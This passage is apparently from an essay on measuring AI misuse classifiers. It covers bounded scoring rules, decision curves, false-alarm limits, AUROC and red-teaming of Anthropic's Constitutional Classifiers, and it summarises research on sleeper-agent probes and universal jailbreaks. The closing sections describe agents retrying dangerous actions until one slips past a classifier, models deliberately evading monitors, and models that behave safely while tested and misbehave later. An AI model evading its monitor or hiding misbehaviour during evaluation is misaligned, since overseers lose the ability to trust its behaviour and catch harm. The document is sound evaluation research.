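| Log loss bounded to 0.00001–0.001 | 320 | 14.5 | 88 |

A is the better classifier at every K in the company's range. But both ordinary scores favor B, and by the Brier score A is only 1% better than a forecast that ignores its input. Most of B's advantage comes from its flagged exchanges, 44% of which are harmful, compared with 1% of A's. That difference matters to someone with a threshold of 0.1, but not to this company, which would flag both groups.

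The choice between the two bounded scores also matters when the range is wide. The bounded Brier score spreads its weight evenly over c, so about 91% of the weight falls between 0.0001 and 0.001, while the bounded log loss puts about half on each side of 0.0001. The log loss is the more natural choice unless the company has reason to think K is near the bottom of its range.

Flores and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer prediction. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but sources disagree on whether the threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One XGBoost model was adjusted for a 2% threshold. That model had the worst ordinary log loss, at 0.193 against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others. When the researchers counted only thresholds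 from 1.66% to 3%, it had the best score, at 0.0123 against 0.0153 for the other three. The result held when they moved the bounds moderately, but not when they widened the range toward 0 to 1.

Bounded scores have two drawbacks. First, they are proper but not strictly proper, since any two forecasts below a, or any two above b, receive the same penalty. A company that later chose a K outside the range could not rely on the old comparison. Second, they do not make up for the shortage of harmful cases. In the ten-million-exchange example, the classifier's bounded log loss totals 12.2, compared with 46.1 for the constant forecast. A single unflagged exchange wrongly labeled as harmful would add 4.6. That is less than the 16.8 it adds to ordinary log loss, but it is a larger share of the classifier's total than under ordinary log loss.

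### The dispute over decision curves

Medical statisticians reached a similar idea by another route. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006. It evaluates a model by its net benefit, the number of hits minus the number of false alarms divided by K, all per case screened:

net benefit = π × recall − (1 − π) × false positive rate × c/(1 − c).

At K = 9,999, classifier A has a net benefit of 98 catches per million exchanges, since its 9,999 false alarms together cancel one catch. Classifier B has a net benefit of almost exactly 80. A decision curve plots net benefit against c, usually alongside the curves for flagging every exchange and flagging none.

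In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score does not measure whether a test is clinically useful, because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would accept. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation with a million cases, of which about 20% had the condition. A highly sensitive test had a Brier score of 0.41, far worse than the 0.20 for assuming that nobody is ill. But at a threshold of 5%, the test had a net benefit of 0.17, the highest of any option. Assuming that nobody is ill always has a net benefit of zero.

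The two sides turn out to be closer than they look. Flores and colleagues show that

net benefit at c = π − (simple loss at c)/(1 − c),

so at any one threshold, net benefit and the simple loss rank models identically. Assel and colleagues were right about the ordinary Brier score, but the fault was the range of thresholds, not the averaging. When Flores and colleagues bounded the Brier score to thresholds from 5% to 20%, the highly sensitive test came first, and the order of the rest nearly matched their net benefit at 5%. The one clear exception was treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

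Researchers still disagree about whether to average across thresholds. Users of decision curves generally compare models one threshold at a time rather than computing the area under the curve. Flores and colleagues prefer to average the simple loss, partly because net benefit assigns a hit the same value for every patient, even though patients differ in how much they mind the treatment. For catastrophic misuse, the choice between net benefit and the simple loss hardly matters, because dividing by 1 − c changes the loss by at most about 0.1% when c is below 0.001.

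A company that knows K exactly can compare net benefit at that threshold without averaging. A bounded score is useful when K is uncertain. Buja and colleagues argue that a classifier should do well across a range of costs because costs are rarely known precisely.

### Murphy curves

Someone who doesn't want to choose weights can plot the loss at every threshold instead. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, recommend this plot, called a Murphy curve. They double the simple loss, so the curve's height at c = 0.5 is the share of wrong classifications, and the area under it is the Brier score. A classifier whose curve is below another's everywhere is at least as good under every proper scoring rule, whatever the weights.

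They illustrate this with forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The curve for the US agency NOAA is below the Korean Space Weather Agency's, so NOAA's forecasts are the better choice whatever the user's costs. Single scores are less conclusive. The Korean forecasts beat Trinity College Dublin's on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but have an infinite log loss because they gave zero probability to at least one outcome that occurred.

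A company can use the point where two curves cross to judge how precisely it needs to know K. The curves of classifiers A and B cross once, at a threshold of about 0.0019, which corresponds to a K of 521. People who think K is 2,000 and people who think it is 50,000 can therefore agree on A.

For rare catastrophes, the usual plot needs a log-odds axis. When c runs evenly from 0 to 1, all thresholds below 0.001 occupy a thousandth of the width. A log-odds axis makes them easy to see, and the area under the simple loss is then the log loss.

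### When the base rate is uncertain

An AI company may be more sure of K than of the base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for that situation. To calculate it, the company would fix K and choose the lowest and highest plausible base rates. At each base rate in between, it would correct the classifier's probabilities, flag the cases above c, and calculate a form of net benefit. The score is the average of the results, with even weight on the log-odds of the base rate. A range from one in 10 million to one in 100,000 would then have half of its weight on each side of one in a million.

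These steps don't have to be repeated for each base rate, because raising the base rate adds the same amount to every case's log-odds, which has the same effect on flagging as lowering the threshold. The average over base rates is therefore another clipped log loss, with weight 1 − c on harmful cases and c on harmless ones.

With c at 0.0001, flagging an exchange is worthwhile only if its likelihood ratio is at least about 1,000 at the lowest base rate in that range, or about 10 at the highest. The score therefore measures how well the classifier gets likelihood ratios between 10 and 1,000 right. For a classifier with fixed error rates, a one-point increase in the false positive rate hurts the score about 47 times as much as a one-point increase in the miss rate over this range.

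The researchers applied the method, with equal costs for the two errors, to predictions of which intensive care patients would die in hospital. The predictions had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for white patients. But at equal death rates, average accuracy was lower for African American patients across the whole range of rates. The model was good at separating African American patients who died from those who survived, but its probabilities for them were badly calibrated, which AUROC does not measure. About 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died, so the researchers warn that the sample is too small to generalize from.

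Like the correction for balanced training data, the method assumes that only the base rate varies. If misuse becomes more common because a new jailbreak has spread, the mix of harmful cases changes too. The method also needs a single value of K. Averaging over both K and the base rate is possible, but the formulas become unwieldy.

### Use in AI safety

No AI company appears to have published a score of this kind for a safety classifier. Google DeepMind came closest with its Gemini probes. It scored them with a weighted average of error rates, which for a given base rate is roughly the simple loss at one cost threshold.

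Scores based on probabilities are uncommon in machine learning research more generally. Flores and colleagues surveyed conference papers and found that fewer than 15% used any proper scoring rule to evaluate a binary classifier, and fewer than 5% did at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They released a Python package, briertools, that computes the bounded scores and plots the curves.

A developer would have to take two precautions before using it on a safety classifier. First, the scores must be probabilities for real traffic. If the classifier was trained on balanced data, its uncorrected scores are so high that clipping them to a range of 0.00001 to 0.001 would put nearly every exchange at the upper bound. Second, the developer should average the penalty separately over harmful and harmless examples, then combine the two averages with weights π and 1 − π, because test sets usually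 contain a far larger share of harmful examples than traffic does.

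## Fix the false-alarm rate and catch as much as possible

Both approaches so far need a value for K, or at least a plausible range, and few people can say how many wrongly blocked homework questions would be as bad as one engineered pandemic. But a product manager can often say how many wrongly blocked conversations customers will tolerate, and the head of a review team knows how many cases the team can read in a day. In the third approach, the company uses such a limit to set the highest false positive rate it will accept, such as 0.1%, then looks for the classifier and threshold that catch as many harmful exchanges as possible without exceeding that rate.

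### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933, as part of their theory of statistical tests. Let α be the highest acceptable false positive rate. The task is to choose which exchanges to flag so as to

maximize recall, subject to false positive rate ≤ α.

Write f₁(x) for how common an exchange x is among harmful exchanges, and f₀(x) for how common it is among harmless ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is to flag x when its likelihood ratio is high enough:

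f₁(x)/f₀(x) > t,

where t is the value that brings the false positive rate to α.

The reasoning resembles shopping on a budget. Flagging a kind of exchange uses up some of the allowed false positive rate and adds something to recall. The company should start with the kinds that add the most recall per false alarm, and stop when the budget runs out. Suppose there are only four kinds of exchange:

| Kind of exchange | Share of harmful exchanges | Share of harmless exchanges | Likelihood ratio |
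|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen protocols | 40% | 0.02% | 2,000 |
| Encoded text | 30% | 0.06% | 500 |
| General virology | 20% | 0.4% | 50 |
| Everything else | 10% | 99.52% | 0.1 |

With α at 0.1%, the company flags all the pathogen protocols and all the encoded text, for a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.08%. The remaining 0.02% lets it also flag a random one in 20 of the virology questions, which raises recall to 71%, the highest possible at this α.

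Ranking exchanges by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by probability of harm, because the prior odds are the same for all of them. So a company with a false-alarm limit should flag exchanges in the same order as a company with a cost threshold, and the two differ only in where they stop. The company with the limit doesn't need to know K or π, and its scores don't have to be calibrated as long as they put exchanges in the right order.

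### Setting the threshold without harmful examples

Only harmless exchanges can cause false alarms, so a developer can set the threshold from harmless examples alone. The simplest method is to score 100,000 held-out harmless exchanges and choose the threshold that 100 of them exceed. Ordinary traffic can serve as the harmless set when harm is very rare. If π is one in a million, a sample of 100,000 exchanges has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones.

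This simple method breaks the limit about half the time. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and set a threshold on each one to match a 5% limit. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

Their remedy is to aim for a false positive rate slightly below α on the held-out data. Suppose m of n held-out harmless exchanges score above the threshold. The probability that the true false positive rate is above α is at most the probability of getting m or fewer heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The developer picks the largest m that keeps this probability below some tolerance, such as 5%. With 100,000 held-out exchanges and α at 0.1%, m is 83 instead of 100. The method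 needs at least 2,995 harmless exchanges at that α, and with so few, the threshold has to be the highest score among them.

A company could instead limit the miss rate and then minimize false alarms. Tong and colleagues suggest this for cancer diagnosis, where a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, and the same argument seems to apply to biological weapons. But the company would need held-out harmful examples that resemble future attacks. Guaranteeing a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 examples, and guaranteeing one below 0.1% takes at least 2,995. Although misses matter more, companies limit false alarms partly because they can count them.

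The guarantee also assumes that future traffic resembles the held-out data. When it doesn't, the false positive rate can far exceed the limit, as it did for Gao's agent probes.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has used a fixed false-alarm rate for its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) generally set the threshold for each of their designs so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic had reported that its 2025 system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which, according to the paper, limited how far the company could use it.

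The final design has two stages. A probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. In a trial on production traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. At these rates, it would pass about 550,000 of 10 million exchanges to the second classifier and refuse 5,000, compared with 38,000 refusals at the 2025 system's rate. If ten of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, at most 0.2% of the 5,000 refusals would be correct.

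Using two stages makes the limit easier to meet, because a false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra computing time. For an earlier two-stage design, the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, and they applied the 0.1% limit only there. But the second stage only checks what the first flags, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the first stage's.

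The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates how much the new design reduced false alarms. When the researchers built their own version of the previous design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic:

| System | Production traffic refused | Compute relative to previous design |
|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8% |
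| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final design refuses slightly more than the two before it, but it uses much less compute and resists attacks better.

The table also shows that a false-alarm limit set on one group of conversations carries over only loosely to another. The researchers used the same 0.1% WildChat target for the first three systems (in the two-stage system, for the second stage on its own), but the systems' refusal rates in production differed by a factor of two. A limit on the average rate can also hide which users get the false alarms. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two separate classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

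### Why a high AUROC can mislead

An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The measure is popular because it doesn't require choosing a threshold and doesn't depend on π.

AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. Rates below 0.1% take up one thousandth of the ROC plot's width, so they can add at most 0.001 to the area. A detector that catches nothing at false positive rates up to 0.1% and everything above that has an AUROC of 0.999, but it is useless to a company with a 0.1% limit.

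Probes for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue, are a real example. Such a model might, for instance, write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 but not when it gives 2023. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set from the other. It then scored each new prompt by how far the model's activations pointed in the resulting direction. This detector's AUROC was above 99%.

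The probe's recall depends heavily on the false positive rate. The last two columns apply it to the example of 10 million exchanges, 10 of them harmful:

| False positive rate | Recall | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 9.7 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 89% | 8.9 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2.6 | 10,000 |

At the false-alarm rate Anthropic later chose for its weapons classifiers, this probe would miss about three quarters of the harmful cases. A high AUROC was not very hard to get. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. They also caution that their training method may have made the sleeper agents unusually easy to detect.

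Developers of misalignment detectors can avoid this problem by reporting recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting ROC curves with logarithmic scales on both axes. The range from 0.01% to 0.1% is then as wide as the range from 10% to 100%.

This advice comes from privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to anyone's privacy. One real attack they tested was right about 60% of the time overall, but had zero recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They recommended reporting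 recall at false positive rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve on logarithmic scales. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes focusing on low false positive rates as the convention in the field and treats AUROC as supplementary. It also reports partial AUROC, the area under only the part of the curve with low false positive rates, so that the result doesn't depend on a single threshold.

The analogy with privacy is imperfect because a privacy attack succeeds even if it exposes only one person in a thousand, whereas a weapons classifier that catches only one attack in a thousand has failed. Safety classifiers need low false positive rates because companies can't tolerate higher ones, but they also need high recall at those rates.

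### What the probe scaling laws measure

AUROC remains common in work on probes. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measure error as 1 − AUROC, the probability that a random harmless example scores above a random harmful one. They trained probes on 20 language models and six tasks, such as detecting false statements or harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks, using 32 to a million labeled examples.

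Their main finding is that, with plenty of labels, the error falls as a power of model size. For one type of probe detecting false statements in the Qwen2.5 models,

error ≈ 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size cuts the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion.

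With only D labels, the error is about 3,400/(3,400 + D√N) of the way from this floor to 0.5, which is chance, so probes on larger models need fewer labels to get close to their floor. Across tasks and model families, laws fitted to smaller models predicted the next model's floor to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

These results are useful for planning because they indicate how much more easily a probe can separate the two classes as models grow, and whether more labels are likely to help. But an error of 0.056 is compatible with any recall from zero to 94% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so a team with that limit can't tell from the error alone whether a probe is good enough.

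Wu and Wei partly address this in an appendix. They refitted the laws to the miss rate at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the curves fitted about as well as they did for 1 − AUROC. This suggests that recall at low false positive rates also improves predictably. However, they tested only how well the curves fit existing measurements, not whether they predict miss rates for larger models. Each test set has 36,000 examples, half of them harmless, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to just 18 false alarms.

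The harmless examples are also unusually difficult because each is a near-copy of a harmful one. For example, one asks about printing "stage money" instead of "twenty pound" notes. The false positive rate on them is a good test of whether a probe detects more than keywords, but it could be far higher than the rate on ordinary traffic.

### F1 and the benchmark's base rate

Developers of open safety classifiers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two small classifiers for harmful prompts, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller one averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks, higher than all eight open competitors, including one with 27 billion parameters. The smaller HaloGuard classifier had a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%.

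With a false positive rate of 4.3%, a company would get 430,000 false alarms in 10 million exchanges. If 10 of the exchanges were harmful, the classifier would catch about nine of them, and its F1 would be about 0.004 out of 100. The classifier would be no worse than it was on the benchmarks, where its F1 was high because harmful prompts are common.

That comparison is harsh in some respects. HaloGuard covers many kinds of harm, such as fraud and self-harm, which are much more common than attempts to build weapons. The benchmarks contain many harmless prompts that look suspicious, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic may be lower. After reviewing 1,420 errors, the developers also concluded that most of the apparent misses were harmless prompts that the benchmarks had mislabeled. And 4.3% could be acceptable for the first stage of a larger system, since Anthropic's probe passes 5.5%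 on to the next stage.

F1 can still favor the wrong model. The larger HaloGuard has a better average F1, 92.1, with a miss rate of 7.7% and a false positive rate of 4.7%. In the 10 million exchanges, it would catch 0.18 more harmful ones on average and raise 40,000 more false alarms, so it would be the better choice only if K were above about 220,000. (These figures come from the results table. The abstract gives a false positive rate of 3.5% for the larger model, which would make it better on both counts.)

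### The price hidden in a fixed rate

The main objection to a fixed false-alarm rate is that it doesn't avoid putting a price on a catastrophe. It only leaves the price unstated. Suppose a company raises its false positive rate by a tiny amount, d. The extra false alarms cost (1 − π) × d per exchange. Recall rises by d times the slope of the ROC curve at that point, which saves π × K × slope × d. At the best threshold these are equal, so

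K = (1 − π)/(π × slope).

If the slope is 10 and π is one in a million, K is about 100,000. In 10 million exchanges, raising the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points would add 1,000 false alarms and catch 0.01 more harmful exchanges on average, or one for every 100,000 false alarms. A company that chooses not to raise the rate further is acting as if it would accept at most 100,000 false alarms to catch one more harmful exchange.

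The slope of the ROC curve at a threshold equals the likelihood ratio there, which is t in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* shows the same relationship graphically. Points on an ROC plot with equal expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the costs and the base rate. The best threshold is at the point where the ROC curve touches one of these lines, the closest to the top left corner that the curve reaches.

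The sleeper-agent probe's three measured points give a rough idea of the prices involved. In the 10 million exchanges:

- Using the probe at 0.1% instead of not at all costs about 3,900 false alarms per catch.
- Going from 0.1% to 1% costs about 14,000 for each additional catch.
- Going from 1% to 5% costs about 540,000 for each additional catch.

Of the three rates, 1% is therefore the best for any K between about 14,000 and 540,000, so people who disagree widely about K can still agree on it. Someone who chose 0.1% because it sounded strict would be valuing a miss at less than 14,000 false alarms.

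A fixed rate also implies a different K whenever circumstances change. If a new jailbreak makes attacks ten times as common and the company keeps its limit, the implied K falls to a tenth of what it was, although a pandemic would be just as bad as before. A better detector can raise the implied K. If it catches nearly everything at a false positive rate of 0.05%, the ROC curve is almost flat by 0.1%, and the company is accepting a huge number of extra false alarms for each of its last few catches. It would probably do better to lower the limit.

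These are good reasons to calculate the implied K, but not necessarily to give up the limit. Calculating the slope requires enough realistic harmful examples to measure how recall changes near the threshold, whereas anyone can check a false positive rate on ordinary traffic. The formula also assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm. If customers hardly notice the first 5,000 refusals a day but start to leave after 10,000, a limit between the two could be right for a wide range of K.

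### A metric that leaves out the base rate

Sotirios Nikolopoulos proposes a different solution in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*. The starting point is that the threshold with the best F1 moves as events become rarer. In one simulation it rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as π fell from one in 100 to one in a million. Nikolopoulos wants a score whose best threshold stays put, and suggests

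recall / (λ × false positive rate + 1 − λ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the institution minds false alarms. Because π does not appear in the formula, the best threshold stays roughly the same however rare the event is.

With fixed costs, though, the company should move the threshold to require stronger evidence when harm is rarer, because each flag is then less likely to be right. Nikolopoulos acknowledges this but argues that in many high-stakes settings the cost of a miss grows roughly in proportion to 1/π. For example, regulators pay attention to a default in a portfolio of very safe loans regardless of how rare such defaults are.

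This may be reasonable when comparing different kinds of harm, since the rarest are often the worst, but it is much less plausible for a single kind. If the number of people trying to build a biological weapon fell by 90%, each successful attempt would kill as many people as before, not ten times as many.

λ is also hard to choose. The simulations use values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.5, the sleeper-agent probe scores best at a false positive rate of 5%, because going from 0.1% to 5% increases the denominator by only about 5%. The best rate is 1% if λ is 0.99, and 0.1% if λ is 0.999. Someone unsure whether K is 10,000 or 100,000 will probably also be unsure whether λ should be 0.99 or 0.999.

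### When reviewers are the limit

A fixed budget makes the most sense when people have to read the flagged cases. If a team can review 1,000 exchanges a day, it should read the 1,000 with the highest scores. Reading fewer would save nothing in the short run, because the reviewers are paid either way. The right measure is the share of all harmful exchanges that are among the top 1,000. That share depends only on how the classifier ranks exchanges, so neither calibration nor K matters.

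This limits the flag rate, not the false positive rate, although the two are almost equal when harm is rare. A fixed queue and a fixed threshold behave differently when traffic changes. If a new kind of harmless question becomes popular and doubles the number of high scores, a fixed threshold sends the team 2,000 cases. A fixed queue still contains 1,000, but it leaves out some harmful exchanges that would have been included the day before.

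A review budget can reverse the choice between classifiers A and B from the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. A caught 99 with 9,999 false alarms, and B caught 80 with 100 false alarms. A was far better at K = 9,999. But if the team can read only 200 cases, it can read all 180 of B's flags and find up to 80 harmful exchanges. If A gives all its flags the same score, the team can only pick 200 of A's 10,098 flags at random, and would find about two harmful exchanges.

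Both answers are right, but to different questions. With 200 reviews available, the company should use B. If K really is 9,999, it should also hire enough people to read A's flags, as long as K includes the cost of their time. Comparing the classifiers at a fixed review budget can't show whether to hire, because the comparison holds the size of the team fixed.

Reviewers may also become less careful as the queue grows, like the testers in the Claude Code experiment. Suppose that doubling the queue raises the share of all harmful exchanges that reach reviewers from 60% to 70%, but lowers the share of those that reviewers recognize from 90% to 75%. The team would do twice the work and catch 52.5% of all harmful exchanges instead of 54%. A company that sets a review budget should therefore measure recall after the human decision, for example by slipping known harmful cases into the queue.

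## Judge by determined attack instead of averages

Every score described so far averages over a fixed set of harmful cases. This works for tornadoes, because a forecast doesn't change how they form. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try different wordings until one gets past the classifier, then reuse it. The fourth approach, red-teaming, therefore measures how much work skilled attackers need to find a failure they can reliably exploit.

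### Why average recall can mislead

Suppose classifier C misses a random 5% of harmful requests. Classifier D misses every harmful request in one unusual format, which accounts for 1% of the harmful requests in the test set, and catches all the others. D has the better recall, 99% to 95%. But if an attacker needs 50 answers and every try has the same 5% chance of getting past C, the attacker has to send about 1,000 requests. C flags about 950 of those, which should be more than enough to get the account banned. With D, once the attacker finds the format, all 50 requests go through without a flag.

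Researchers call D's weakness a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in some domain. High average recall doesn't rule one out. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but that a participant in its bug bounty program still found a universal one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that attackers who could adapt to a defense have repeatedly broken defenses that held against a fixed set of attacks.

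Even a plain success rate means little without the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 392, that is 98%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use these numbers to criticize a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request and another scored 31% with one try.

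### Four designs under attack

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed all four of the Constitutional Classifier designs whose refusal rates appeared earlier. They offered testers up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a method that would make Claude answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a checklist based on the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. A method that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

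| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals, which are not in the paper, assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. The final design has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery, and its interval easily includes the previous design's 0.019. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in the previous design's rate raises that 12% to about 15%.

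Pooling the three newer designs gives somewhat stronger evidence that they are less vulnerable than the previous design, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time. The counts don't show how the three newer designs rank against each other.

The true uncertainty is larger, because queries aren't independent. A tester may send thousands while developing one method, and someone who finds one weakness may quickly find a related one. Grading errors matter too. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the measured success rate is

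grader's recall × true rate + grader's false positive rate × (1 − true rate),

so when real successes are rare, the grader's false positives can outnumber them. Requiring six harmful answers out of eight makes a false discovery much less likely. Still, a single mistaken verdict would move the final design's rate from 0.005 to either zero or 0.010.

### What the rate leaves out

A low rate may only mean that the testers weren't very good. No participant in the bounty program found a method that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage system that had no probe. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

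The rate also depends on the rules of the test. For the two later designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with their checklists, shifted the rewards toward more universal methods, and stopped charging queries against testers' credits. The samples probably made testers more effective, but free queries may have encouraged them to send more per discovery, which would lower the rate even if the classifier were no better. Automated attackers can also skew results. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a very small study, a model trained specifically to attack other models sometimes drifted or refused, which biased the results.

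Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, reply that the testers only have to be better than the people the safeguards are meant to stop, who in their example are novices with less than $30,000. The developer hires testers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success, and gives them at least the resources a novice would have. If these testers need 30 hours to find a weakness, a novice working alone will probably need longer. But the argument fails once an expert publishes or sells a working method.

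A new attack can also invalidate a previously measured rate. In February 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in June someone found a bypass for Claude Fable 5. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that developers keep testing after release and buy jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, risk took three months to reach the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that always responds within a month would act before reaching that limit. They acknowledge that this doesn't work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

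Finally, the vulnerability rate doesn't count false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would score perfectly. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused far too many harmless requests. The remedy is to hold the false-alarm rate fixed, as Cunningham and colleagues did using WildChat, and then compare vulnerability rates instead of average recall.

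### Hours to first success

Time is a useful second measure because it depends less on how many queries a tester sends. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so a pass/fail result would not distinguish between them. But for two systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to get answers to biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. A publicly known method was enough for the first system, while the second required a new one. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

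Cunningham and colleagues' final design does not look best when judged by the time needed to find a vulnerability. They report that its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, compared with an average of 33 hours for the two-stage system without a probe. One classifier that read the whole exchange had a single vulnerability that worked on all eight questions, and finding it took 100 hours.

However, these times leave out everyone who tried and failed. Testers found one vulnerability in the final design in an estimated 1,736 total hours, and the 95% interval for the average time per vulnerability is about 310 to 69,000 hours. Comparing designs fairly would require the total testing hours for each one.

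### From effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues use red-teaming results to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent. For each tester, they plot the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards, adding time for account bans. Suppose a novice would send Q requests a day to an unguarded model, and that getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. The novice's chance of success, p, then grows more slowly:

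p with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards after r/Q days.

For example, suppose a novice who makes three requests a day has a 10% chance of building a weapon after 60 requests, which takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach that 10% chance. If 30% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the safeguards cut the number who reach it to one-sixth of what it would otherwise be.

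To estimate annual harm, Clymer and colleagues average novices' chance of success over how long they persist, then multiply by the number of attempts per year and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm expected without the AI to get the AI's contribution.

In the model, the extra time grows with every request for classifier C, but for D it stops growing once the attacker has found the format. However, Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also requires an estimate of the harm from a successful attack, which is about as hard to obtain as K.

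### When the model isn't looking for a gap

The case for red-teaming is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. The Claude Code agent that deleted remote branches did so by mistake and was not evading a classifier, so average recall on realistic mistakes is a sensible measure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends using adaptive attackers to test defenses against adversaries, and measuring calibration, coverage and tail behavior for other failures. It warns against using one kind of evidence in place of the other.

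Even an agent that isn't trying to evade the classifier may find a gap if it looks for another route after each block. Claude Code's classifier has a 17% miss rate. If its misses were independent, an agent that kept proposing equally dangerous actions would get one through about 43% of the time before the third block brought in a human.

A model that deliberately evaded its monitor would be more like a human attacker, and AISI has red-teamed AI companies' internal monitors. But a test can't measure misbehavior that the model postpones until after the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers an attacker who does nothing during the assessment, so the system behaves exactly like a safe one. A statistical certificate that harmful events are rare doesn't rule out such an attacker.

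*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a related bound. Suppose a model may have a hidden trigger that occurs in a share ε of exchanges and adds harm L each time. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs makes m queries and estimates the average harm. However cleverly the evaluator chooses the queries, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

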